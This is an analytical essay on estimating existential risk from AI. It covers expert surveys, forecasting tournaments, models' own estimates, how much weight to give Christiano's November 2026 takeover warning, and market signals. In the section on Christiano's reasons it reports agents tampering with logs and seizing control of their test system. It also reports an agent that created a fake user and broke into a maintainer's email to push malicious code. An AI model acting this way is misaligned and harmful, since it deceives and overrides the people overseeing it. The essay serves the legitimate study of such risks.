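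The institute's expert panel provides a rough check on the reader's 20% chance within three years. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a 25% chance that, if they did agree, it would be by 2039. Together these imply a 20% chance by 2039, about 13 years after the survey. If both forecasts were of the same thing, the reader would be assuming that AI will arrive more than four times as fast as the panel expects, which would make the panel's error about as large as the one on MATH. The forecasts differ somewhat, because the panel's AGI has to outperform very good professionals on almost all the useful work in every mainly non-physical occupation, and AI might transform the economy before it could do that. Even so, a reader who holds to 20% has already allowed for a great deal of underestimation and should not raise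 the estimate further to correct for it.

None of this changes the conditional risks, which need separate evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) likewise treats them separately, asking panel members how likely various harms are if AI progresses at a given speed.

Suppose the risk is 15% if advanced AI arrives early and 8% if it arrives later this century, and the chance of arrival this century stays at 80%. Doubling the chance of early arrival from 10% to 20% then raises the total risk only from 7.1% (10% × 15% + 70% × 8%) to 7.8% (20% × 15% + 60% × 8%), because the added probability comes from later arrival, which already carried an 8% risk. A reader who concluded that people underestimate everything about AI might double both conditional risks too, which would give a total of 15.6%. Almost all of that increase would come from treating evidence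 about speed as evidence about danger.

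## Comparing the estimate with surveys and forecasts

The illustrative reader's 7.8% is one person's estimate. If people who know more about AI or have better forecasting records gave very different figures, the reader would need a reason to disagree with them. Several groups have answered similar questions since 2022, and their typical answers range from 0.12% to about 50%.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median | Mean |
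|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | – |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| "Concerned" group in a joint study | 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 | 20% | – |
| "Sceptic" group in the same study | 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | – |
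| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no time limit | 10% | 18.3% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Published March 2026 | Nearly the same | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| 241 language models | November 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no time limit | 10.0% | 10.2% |

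### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its main question about existential risk was how likely progress in AI is to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This description nearly matches what "existential catastrophe" means, though it might not cover a permanent dictatorship run by people.

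*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2023 round had 2,778 participants, of whom 1,321 answered this question. For the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and analysed 1,580 replies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published the findings in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, before the attack on Hugging Face and that autumn's mathematics results.

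The median doubled between the two rounds, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people near the middle change their answers. The range of answers is more striking, since in the December 2024 figures in Hanania's essay *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more. Hanania concludes that non-experts have no consensus to defer to.

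In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about slowing development. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow work on the most advanced systems. Sandle's figure of more than half probably comes from the same survey and includes those who wanted to stop that work. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and 29.1% expected it to be bad. Someone might call a risk plausible at 2% or at 60%, so these answers can't confirm or contradict the reader's 7.8%.

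The Forecasting Research Institute gave participants much longer to think in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. They worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. They underestimated how soon AI would reach gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) recalls that AI experts and superforecasters often agreed about what AI would do in the short term but not about extinction, and that neither group persuaded the other much.

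### How the question and the sample change the answer

Small differences in a question's wording can have large effects on the answers. In December 2024, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so much of the 56-year gap probably comes from the wording.

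Answers about existential risk varied less. *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) reports that between 41.2% and 51.4% of researchers in the 2023 round put the risk above 10%, depending on the version of the question. The typical answer was also 5% when the question covered only the next 100 years. Either researchers expected any catastrophe to happen within a century, or they paid little attention to the time limit.

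Changing the definition of a catastrophe matters far more. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks and judged that 18 had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business went on as usual. But losses of $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic. That is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth step, and even that damage falls far short of the end of human control.

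The survey result also depends on who replied, and only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted for the latest round did. If the other 90% would have given an average of 5%, the mean for everyone contacted would be about 6% rather than 18.3%. Nobody knows whether their views differ that much, or in which direction. Mitchell, a researcher who ignored an earlier invitation, suggests in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that junior people and those keen to make their voices heard are more likely to answer. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), selection may also favour people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to, are probably underrepresented. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the leader of the surveys replies that misconceptions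 about the method have made it seem less robust than it is.

Self-selection is stronger still when people come because of the topic. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gave a mean of 50.5% before the event. The event's organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and AI had advanced in the two years since the researchers' survey, so self-selection may not explain the whole difference. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies, one of whom put the chance of extinction at about 50%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found them largely through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are unrepresentative.

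Even with a perfect sample, someone using a survey has to choose between the median and the mean. If six of ten researchers say 5% and four say 35%, the median is 5% and the mean is 17%, a gap much like the one in the 2023 survey. By the sum rule, someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to have the right figure should use the mean. But a few careless or extreme answers can shift the mean a lot, so someone who distrusts the high answers has reason to prefer the median.

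### Two groups that could not persuade each other

In April and May 2023 Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI risk. They recruited 11 experts in the field who were concerned about the risk and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy and members of the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned experts. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

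The question was whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. A collapse counted only if world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. This definition leaves out most permanent dictatorships, as well as a world where people live comfortably but AI systems hold all the power.

At the start, the median concerned participant gave 25% and the median sceptic 0.10%. Eight weeks later these figures had moved only to 20% and 0.12%, and the debate caused little of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

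The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their estimates as much as possible. In an example of a fairly good crux, a concerned participant starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The two possibilities average out to the original estimate:

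20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7% = 25%

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments, but a demonstration of this ability would worry them. If it had not appeared by 2030, after years of further progress, the concerned group would worry less. Yet the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

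Most other cruxes mattered to only one of the groups. The concerned participants wanted to know how alignment research would go, while the sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop new lethal technologies or catch an AI system seeking power harmfully. Neither group gave much weight to near-term economic effects or to progress in many of AI's abilities. By these participants' own account, then, a burst of mathematical proofs from AI would probably not resolve most of the dispute.

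Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the years before 2030 also explained little of the disagreement.

Differences in long-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic did not expect this until 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts of harm over the next 1,000 years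 were close. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or lead to very low human well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%.

The two groups also had different general views of the world. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust arguments with several steps. Eight weeks of debate is unlikely to change assumptions that people may have held for decades.

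The sceptics' figure of 0.12% therefore does not mean that they believe AI is safe. Some of them called their own figures worryingly high, and much of their disagreement with the concerned group is about when the danger will come. Neither group's figure represents experts in general, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who disagreed.

### What 241 language models answered

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. He ran each model five times at every level of reasoning it offered. At their default settings, the middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of researchers in the 2023 survey. When Kauk asked for the most likely cause, 88% of the answers were loss of control over AI.

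The agreement looks impressive, but developers train their models on much of the same human writing. If every estimate has an error of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n estimates is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 241 models are equivalent to about two independent estimates. By the same formula, with a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,489 researchers who answered some version of the risk question in the latest AI Impacts survey would be equivalent to about ten independent respondents. Nobody has measured the true correlation, but it is unlikely to be zero because researchers read the same papers and know one another. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds.

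Kauk himself thinks the models probably echo human text. 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and more reasoning barely changed their estimates. Half of the models came out before March 2026, so that half can't have learned the 10% median from the survey published in September. They could still have picked up 10% elsewhere, since well-known people have repeated that figure or a similar one for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* adds that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

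The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. This doesn't fit the explanation that all the models simply repeat the same human opinions. The more expensive models may have judged the risk better, or they may just have reproduced a different mixture of opinions. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training to see whether its answer changes. Until someone does this, a reader who has already taken the human surveys into account should give the models' answers almost no additional weight.

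### Whether these probabilities are too unreliable for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Unlike car accidents, AI catastrophe has no record of similar cases, and unlike asteroid strikes, it has no well-tested theory behind it. They conclude that the estimates are personal judgements that only look like measurements.

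A good forecasting record is weak evidence that a forecaster's very small probabilities are accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each, and none of them happens. Even if the 1% estimates were exactly right, this would happen about 5% of the time. Distinguishing a true risk of 1% from one of 0.1% would therefore take hundreds of settled questions, all about events other than human extinction.

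Many survey respondents may not have thought about the question for long either. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist quoted by Scientific American, doubts that most of them analyse the risk carefully. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the central idea in Carlsmith's argument. Someone can have good reasons for worry or calm without knowing the term, but this suggests that many experts have not considered the main argument in detail.

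Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would be worth having across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. They object to using a speculative probability estimate to justify burdensome restrictions on people who reasonably reject that estimate.

The usual reply is that every decision implies some probability, whether or not anyone states it. Suppose preventing a catastrophe would be worth 1,000 times the cost of a rule, and the rule would prevent one catastrophe in ten. The rule is then worth its cost if the risk is above 1%, because

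1% × 1/10 × 1,000 = 1

A government that weighs costs and benefits this way and rejects the rule is acting as if the risk were below 1%, even if it refuses to name a number.

This reply is right about the harm that doing nothing could cause, but it doesn't make the estimates more reliable. In the example, a government only needs to know whether the risk is above 1%, so the difference between 5% and 20% would not matter. One sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues similarly said that a 1% risk of most people dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% risk. But the study's two final figures, 0.12% and 20%, fall on opposite sides of the 1% threshold. In such a case, Narayanan and Kapoor's warning matters, and a policy that is useful at either figure has a clear advantage.

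A low estimate can also mislead policymakers if the forecaster assumed that they would act. A commenter on Hanania's essay suggests that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to restrict dangerous AI. If so, their low figures are no argument against restricting it. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did expect warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

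### How far to move towards other people's estimates

Before moving towards anyone else's estimate, the reader should restate it for the same outcome and period as their own. For example, they should compare a forecast that assumes rapid progress with their conditional risk for an early arrival, not with their total risk. They should then count people who rely on the same sources as one group, and decide what combined weight, w, to give the other groups. The weight should be high if those groups seem to have evidence that the reader lacks, and low if the reader understands their reasons and knows which assumption to reject.

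There are two common ways to combine the estimates. One is to average the probabilities, using each group's mean where it is available. The other is to average on a scale of odds, where the odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p):

Combined odds = (own odds)^(1 − w) × (others' odds)^w

The choice of method can matter a great deal. Giving equal weight to 20% and 0.12% produces 10% when averaging probabilities and 1.7% when averaging odds, because averaging odds gives much more influence to someone who is almost sure there is no danger. Since neither method is clearly right, a cautious rule is to use both. Under this rule, the original estimate stays the same if one result is above it and the other below, and moves to the nearer result if both are on the same side.

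Suppose the illustrative reader gives equal weight to the latest AI Impacts survey and the tournament's superforecasters, with a combined weight of one third. The survey question is close to the reader's own, so its median of 10% and mean of 18.3% need no adjustment. The superforecasters' figure of 0.38% covers only extinction. If the reader thinks extinction makes up a third of existential catastrophes, the equivalent figure is about 1.1%.

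Averaging probabilities gives a combined figure of 9.7% for the two groups and a new estimate of 8.4% for the reader. Averaging odds, using the survey's median, gives 3.5% and 6.0%. The reader's current estimate of 7.8% lies between 6.0% and 8.4%, so it can stay the same. A reader who trusted only the superforecasters, and gave them the same weight of one third, would get 5.6% from averaging probabilities and 4.2% from averaging odds. Both are below 7.8%, so that reader should lower the estimate to 5.6%, the nearer of the two.

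## How much a confident prediction of imminent arrival is worth

Surveys and tournaments combine many people's answers. A warning from one prominent person is harder to use, because there is seldom a record of how often such warnings come true. Suppose the illustrative reader, who gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within three years, hears a respected researcher say that it is almost here.

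### From a prediction to a new probability

The value of the announcement depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the announcement is if arrival is near than if it is not. The ratio multiplies the reader's odds:

New odds = old odds × P(prediction | near) / P(prediction | not near)

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by a ratio of 3 raises the odds to 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75, or 43%. The table applies the same calculation to three imaginary speakers.

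| Speaker | Chance of the warning if arrival is near | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual enthusiast | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Careful researcher | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| Very reluctant expert | 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% |

The enthusiast is the most likely of the three to give a warning when one is due, but his warning is the least informative because he would probably have given it anyway.

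A speaker's confidence matters only as far as it changes this ratio. Suppose a forecaster who started from the same 20% as the reader now says there is a 90% chance of arrival within three years. If her 90% forecasts come true nine times in ten, her statement has a ratio of 36, and the reader should adopt her figure. If they come true only three times in ten, the ratio is about 1.7, and the reader should move to 30%.

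How much a warning is worth also depends on how it reached the reader. If 100 prominent researchers each have a 3% chance of sounding the alarm when arrival is far off, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will, and newspapers will report it. The news that "a leading expert" has given a warning therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.05. A warning can be worth much more if it comes from someone the reader had decided in advance to take seriously.

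### Track record, inside knowledge and motives

A good record raises the ratio if it shows that the speaker doesn't give false alarms. Elon Musk's yearly promises of self-driving cars made each new promise nearly worthless as evidence. A prediction of imminent arrival is more informative when it comes from someone who had long expected slow progress, though that person may have overcorrected after being surprised.

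A forecaster's actions can show whether they believe the forecast. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 90% chance that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years, and possibly much sooner. Anthropic was investing more cautiously than that forecast might suggest. But a company that buys computing power for tenfold annual growth can go bankrupt if the growth comes a little late, so Anthropic's caution is only weak evidence that Amodei doubts his forecast.

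People inside AI companies may also know things that outsiders don't. Fortune (2025) reported that Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, can attend the for-profit company's board meetings and see the information the board receives about safety decisions. Such access makes a warning more valuable when the insider sees evidence that would look different if arrival were distant, but it adds little if insiders are extrapolating the same trends as outsiders.

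A financial motive lowers the ratio by making false alarms more likely. The head of an AI company can attract investors by saying that extremely powerful systems are close, and a safety charity can attract donors by saying that there is little time left. Suppose such a motive raises the careful researcher's chance of giving the warning from 60% to 70% if arrival is near, and from 20% to 40% if it is not. The ratio then falls from 3 to 1.75, so the warning still raises the reader's credence, but to 30% rather than 43%.

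Warnings that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A slowdown would cost his employer money, but his motive isn't entirely clear, since strict rules can hurt a company's smaller rivals more than the company itself.

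### Several speakers, one piece of evidence

If three careful researchers reached the same conclusion from unrelated evidence, the reader could multiply their likelihood ratios. Three ratios of 3 multiply to 27, which would raise a probability of 20% to 87%. But if all three were repeating one report, the combined ratio would still be about 3, which would raise the probability to only 43%.

Something close to the second case happened in November 2026. Three researchers from METR, the testing organisation, spent weeks at Anthropic studying private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR published its assessment on 5 November, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. METR estimated that AI models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on tasks with clear scores, but could not publish some of the underlying data, according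 to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026).

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, then moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. He and his colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland as saying that the METR report was the biggest single influence on these forecasts. It also quotes METR as saying that it would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and that it guessed AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

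A reader can allow for shared evidence by giving the report one ratio and each speaker a smaller one for what they add. If the report's ratio is 2.5 and each of three speakers adds a factor of 1.2, the combined ratio is about 4.3, which raises the reader's 20% to 52%. If the reader had already taken the report into account, the three speakers together would add a factor of only about 1.7.

### Christiano's warning

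Christiano, who had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. He began by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems are in charge and people cannot stop them. He or Donald Trump would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the American military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover. He told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room.

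He gave some of his figures in the lectures and others in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published on 16 November. They are easy to confuse with one another and with his earlier estimates.

| When he gave it | What might happen | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI takeover at any time | 22% | – |
| 2023 | Takeover in which many or most humans die | 10–20% | – |
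| 2023 | Advanced AI by 2030; by 2040 | 15%; 40% | – |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within one year; within three | 4%; 15% | – |
| 9 November 2026 | AI takeover | About 50% | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can |
| 16 November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% | Significantly above 10% if developers race ahead without precautions |
| 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year | About a third | The industry does not slow down |

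The 22% figure comes from a post summarised by Longterm Wiki, and the 2023 dates for advanced AI come from Patel's *Paul Christiano*. Infobae gives the September figures, citing Gizmodo. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports the November interview and Christiano's statement that he was speaking as a private citizen.

Accounts of the lectures differ on two details. In the transcript, the coin flip has a condition but no deadline, while *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) attaches it to the next three years. The other detail is the shorter period in which Christiano sees meaningful risk. The transcript of the first lecture and Wells both have "six to 12 months". BetaKit's account of the second lecture has "six to 18 months", so Christiano may have named a longer period that night. He went back to six to 12 months in the interview.

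Christiano also stressed that all such numbers are subjective, and that one person might say 10% and another 50% or 90%.

### His reasons

Christiano expects that AI will soon do most of the research that improves AI. The autumn's burst of mathematical results and the METR report had shifted his view of how quickly this could happen. He also cited a Center for AI Safety test that uses freelance jobs of about ten hours each. According to Infobae, he said that AI systems completed fewer than 2% of these jobs acceptably a year earlier and about 40% by November. He told his audience that progress must slow eventually, but that he saw no evidence it would do so in the next four years.

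Like Carlsmith's, his argument about danger begins with training. Rewarding AI systems for high scores may teach them to pursue high scores for their own sake, and punishing them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more skilfully. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents tampered with logs and eventually gained control of the OpenAI system running their test. Christiano and Wiblin describe this as nearly how a takeover attempt would go, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and were not trying to take over completely.

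Christiano then gave an example of an agent that did treat a person as an obstacle. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's maintainer stood in its way, the agent invented a user to argue that the change was reasonable and broke into the maintainer's email, according to Shivaune Field (2026) in *‘Sock puppets’*. The agent was still only trying to complete its task, so, like the Hugging Face agents, it showed no wider ambition.

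He would like developers to stop improving their training methods until their security is good enough to prevent theft. Otherwise, he argues, if a company paused over safety, a rival could steal its work and get ahead. He told Patel that the security work would take months, perhaps a year, and admitted that few people share his view.

### Hinton and the sceptics

Hinton introduced Christiano on the second night and supported the warning. He said people could still avoid the dangers if they took the warning seriously, and he asked governments and large technology companies to stop denying the threat. Shivaune Field reports that Hinton compared a human supervising a much more intelligent machine to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. He also admitted that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, and that he had spent his career assuming machines smarter than people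 would be a good thing. Myle (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year Warnings*, reports that Hinton was preparing to give government leaders in Dublin a similar warning, also with a horizon of about three years.

Hinton's support adds less than a second independent opinion would. He co-founded the AI Safety Foundation, which runs the lectures, and sits on its nominating committee (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, 2026). Beth Barnes, the head of METR, is also on the committee. People who already take the danger seriously were likely to choose a lecturer who does too.

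Some of the doubts about Christiano's warning concern motive. Gizmodo noted that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from urgency, although it thought that stopping at this explanation would be cynical. Christiano runs one such organisation, the Alignment Research Center. His seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board creates a conflicting interest, because the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI's for-profit company, and a halt to work on training methods could reduce the value of that stake. One commenter on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* complained that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave in "low-integrity ways".

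Other doubts concern the scenario itself. Christiano told Patel that an incident like the one at Hugging Face could be very hard to recover from if the agents were far more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, agrees but suspects that many people don't believe this. He lists ways such an incident might end well: the AI might get its reward and stop seeking more control, it might hold back because of the consequences, or people might notice in time.

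Patel also asked why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Customers may take time to adopt new systems, but if revenue kept lagging, that would suggest the gains METR measured on tasks with clear scores were not carrying over to other work. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks everyone should allow for superintelligence in 2027, says some people have overreacted by treating it as the expected outcome.

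### What the warning is worth to the illustrative reader

Most of Christiano's figures are about takeover, so they combine a view about when advanced AI will arrive with a view about how dangerous it will be. Only the first belongs in an estimate of arrival. The most relevant figure is the one-third chance of superintelligence within a year, assuming the industry does not slow down. Someone who sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent arrival that year would lower the estimate to 25% (75% × one third).

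He had long expected fairly gradual progress, and he told Patel that the most obvious error in his past predictions was expecting AI to move much more slowly than it did. This record helps his case because it doesn't suggest a habit of false alarms, but it also shows that he can be badly wrong about pace.

He may also have inside knowledge, since he is on the foundation's safety committee and attends the for-profit company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. But others can examine the reasons he gave, except for METR's unpublished data.

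His own revisions give a rough idea of how strong he thinks the new evidence is. In September he gave a 50% chance that AI progress would keep accelerating, and in November about two thirds, which doubles the odds. His estimate of the one-year risk rose from 4% to about 10%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7, if catastrophic loss of control and takeover mean the same thing.

A ratio of about 3 therefore seems reasonable for a reader who had not followed the autumn's events, and it raises the chance of arrival within three years from 20% to 43%. A reader who had already allowed for the mathematics and the METR report should use a ratio nearer 1.5, which gives 27%. A ratio of 10 is hard to defend, because even if Christiano were certain to give this warning when arrival was within three years, he would have to be at most 10% likely to give it when arrival was further away.

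### What interest rates would show

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their behaviour might be better evidence than what people say. In January 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed a test of investors' beliefs in *AGI and the EMH*, named after the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know. If people expected AI to make them much richer soon, or to kill them, they would have less reason to save, which should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Long-term real rates were low, so the paper concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

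The simplest version of the theory is

r = δ + h + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, δ is people's impatience, h is the yearly chance that they die before spending their savings, and g is the growth rate of their spending. The number γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With γ at 1, δ at 1%, g at 2% and h close to zero, the real rate is 3%.

Uncertain arrival raises interest rates less than certain arrival does. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that growth rises to 19% a year after three years, fast enough to double output every four years. After a decade, they would be 3.6 times as rich as now if growth sped up and 1.2 times as rich if it didn't, so a dollar repaid in the fast-growth case would be worth much less to them. A ten-year bond would have to pay about 1.5 percentage points more each year to compensate. If the chance of fast growth were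 43%, the increase would be about 3.5 points.

Fear of catastrophe alone would be much harder to detect in interest rates. A 3% chance that everyone dies before a bond pays out adds only about 0.3 percentage points to its annual yield, and ordinary changes in government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide that. So interest rates are a better test of belief in rapid growth than of belief in catastrophe, and even a large rise would not show whether investors expected growth or catastrophe.

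Later evidence partly supports the theory. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared many countries and found that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. But in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term American bond yields fell on average around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple theory, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or to think extreme outcomes less likely.

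Investors might also believe in rapid change without raising rates. If the gains went to a few owners while most workers feared for their jobs, the workers might save more, which would push rates down. An investor who expects human extinction has little reason to bet on it, because they couldn't spend the winnings. One who expects enormous growth also has less reason to bet, because the winnings would come when an extra dollar mattered least. And if only a small group of investors believed in early arrival, they might not have enough money to move the market.

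The illustrative reader can treat bond prices like any other evidence. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a clear rise in long-term real rates if transformative AI is near and a 10% chance if it is not. If rates then stayed flat, the likelihood ratio would be 75/90, or about 0.83, and the reader's estimate, which had moved to 43% after Christiano's warning, would fall to 38%. If rates rose, the ratio would be 2.5 and the estimate would go from 43% to 65%. Some of the rise in rates might be due to investors who had listened to Christiano, in which case the reader would be counting part of his evidence twice.

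## How the estimate changes if arrival is near

Christiano's warning raised the illustrative reader's credence in arrival within three years from 20% to 43%. This does not double the risk of existential catastrophe, because the reader already expected much of the danger that now looks near to come later in the century. Whether an early arrival would be more or less dangerous than a late one is a separate question.

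### Near risk and total risk

The reader first has to divide the remaining 57% between later arrival and no arrival this century. Later arrival was three times as likely before the warning, and keeping that proportion gives 43% for later arrival and 14% for none. The conditional risks stay at 15% and 8%.

| When transformative AI arrives | Credence before | Credence after | Conditional risk | Contribution before | Contribution after |
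|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within three years | 20% | 43% | 15% | 3.0% | 6.4% |
| Later this century | 60% | 43% | 8% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| Not this century | 20% | 14% | 0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 7.8% | 9.9% |

(The last column doesn't quite add up because of rounding.)

The near risk, the part of the total that comes from arrival within three years, more than doubles, from 3% to 6.4%. The total rises by only about a quarter because the risk from later arrival falls. In 1,000 futures, the estimate after the warning includes 34 more catastrophes that follow an early arrival and 14 fewer that follow a later one. Near risk differs slightly from the chance of a catastrophe within three years, since a system that arrives in the third year might cause one some years later.

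A short formula gives the total for any credence p in early arrival. If AI does not arrive within three years, there is a 75% chance that it arrives later this century, so the average risk in those futures is 75% × 8%, or 6%. The total is then

p × 15% + (1 − p) × 6% = 6% + p × 9%

Each ten-point increase in the probability of early arrival adds 0.9 points to the total. Certainty of early arrival would bring the total to 15%, which is less than twice the original 7.8% and the highest it can go on news about timing alone.

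The result depends slightly on which other probabilities the reader lowers when raising the probability of early arrival. If the chance of no arrival this century stays at 20%, and all the added probability comes from later arrival, the total is 9.4%.

### When a nearer date lowers the total

Suppose another reader thinks an early arrival would be safer, with a conditional risk of 6%, compared with 10% for a later one. This reader starts with a 1.2% risk from the next three years and a 7.2% total risk for the century. The same warning more than doubles the three-year risk, to 2.6%, but lowers the total for the century to 6.9%. Certainty of early arrival would lower that total to 6%.

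The warning lowers the total risk only if the conditional risk for early arrival is below three quarters of the risk for later arrival, because AI that doesn't arrive within three years has a 25% chance of not arriving this century at all. If the risk were 7% for early arrival and 8% for later arrival, the warning would still raise the total a little.

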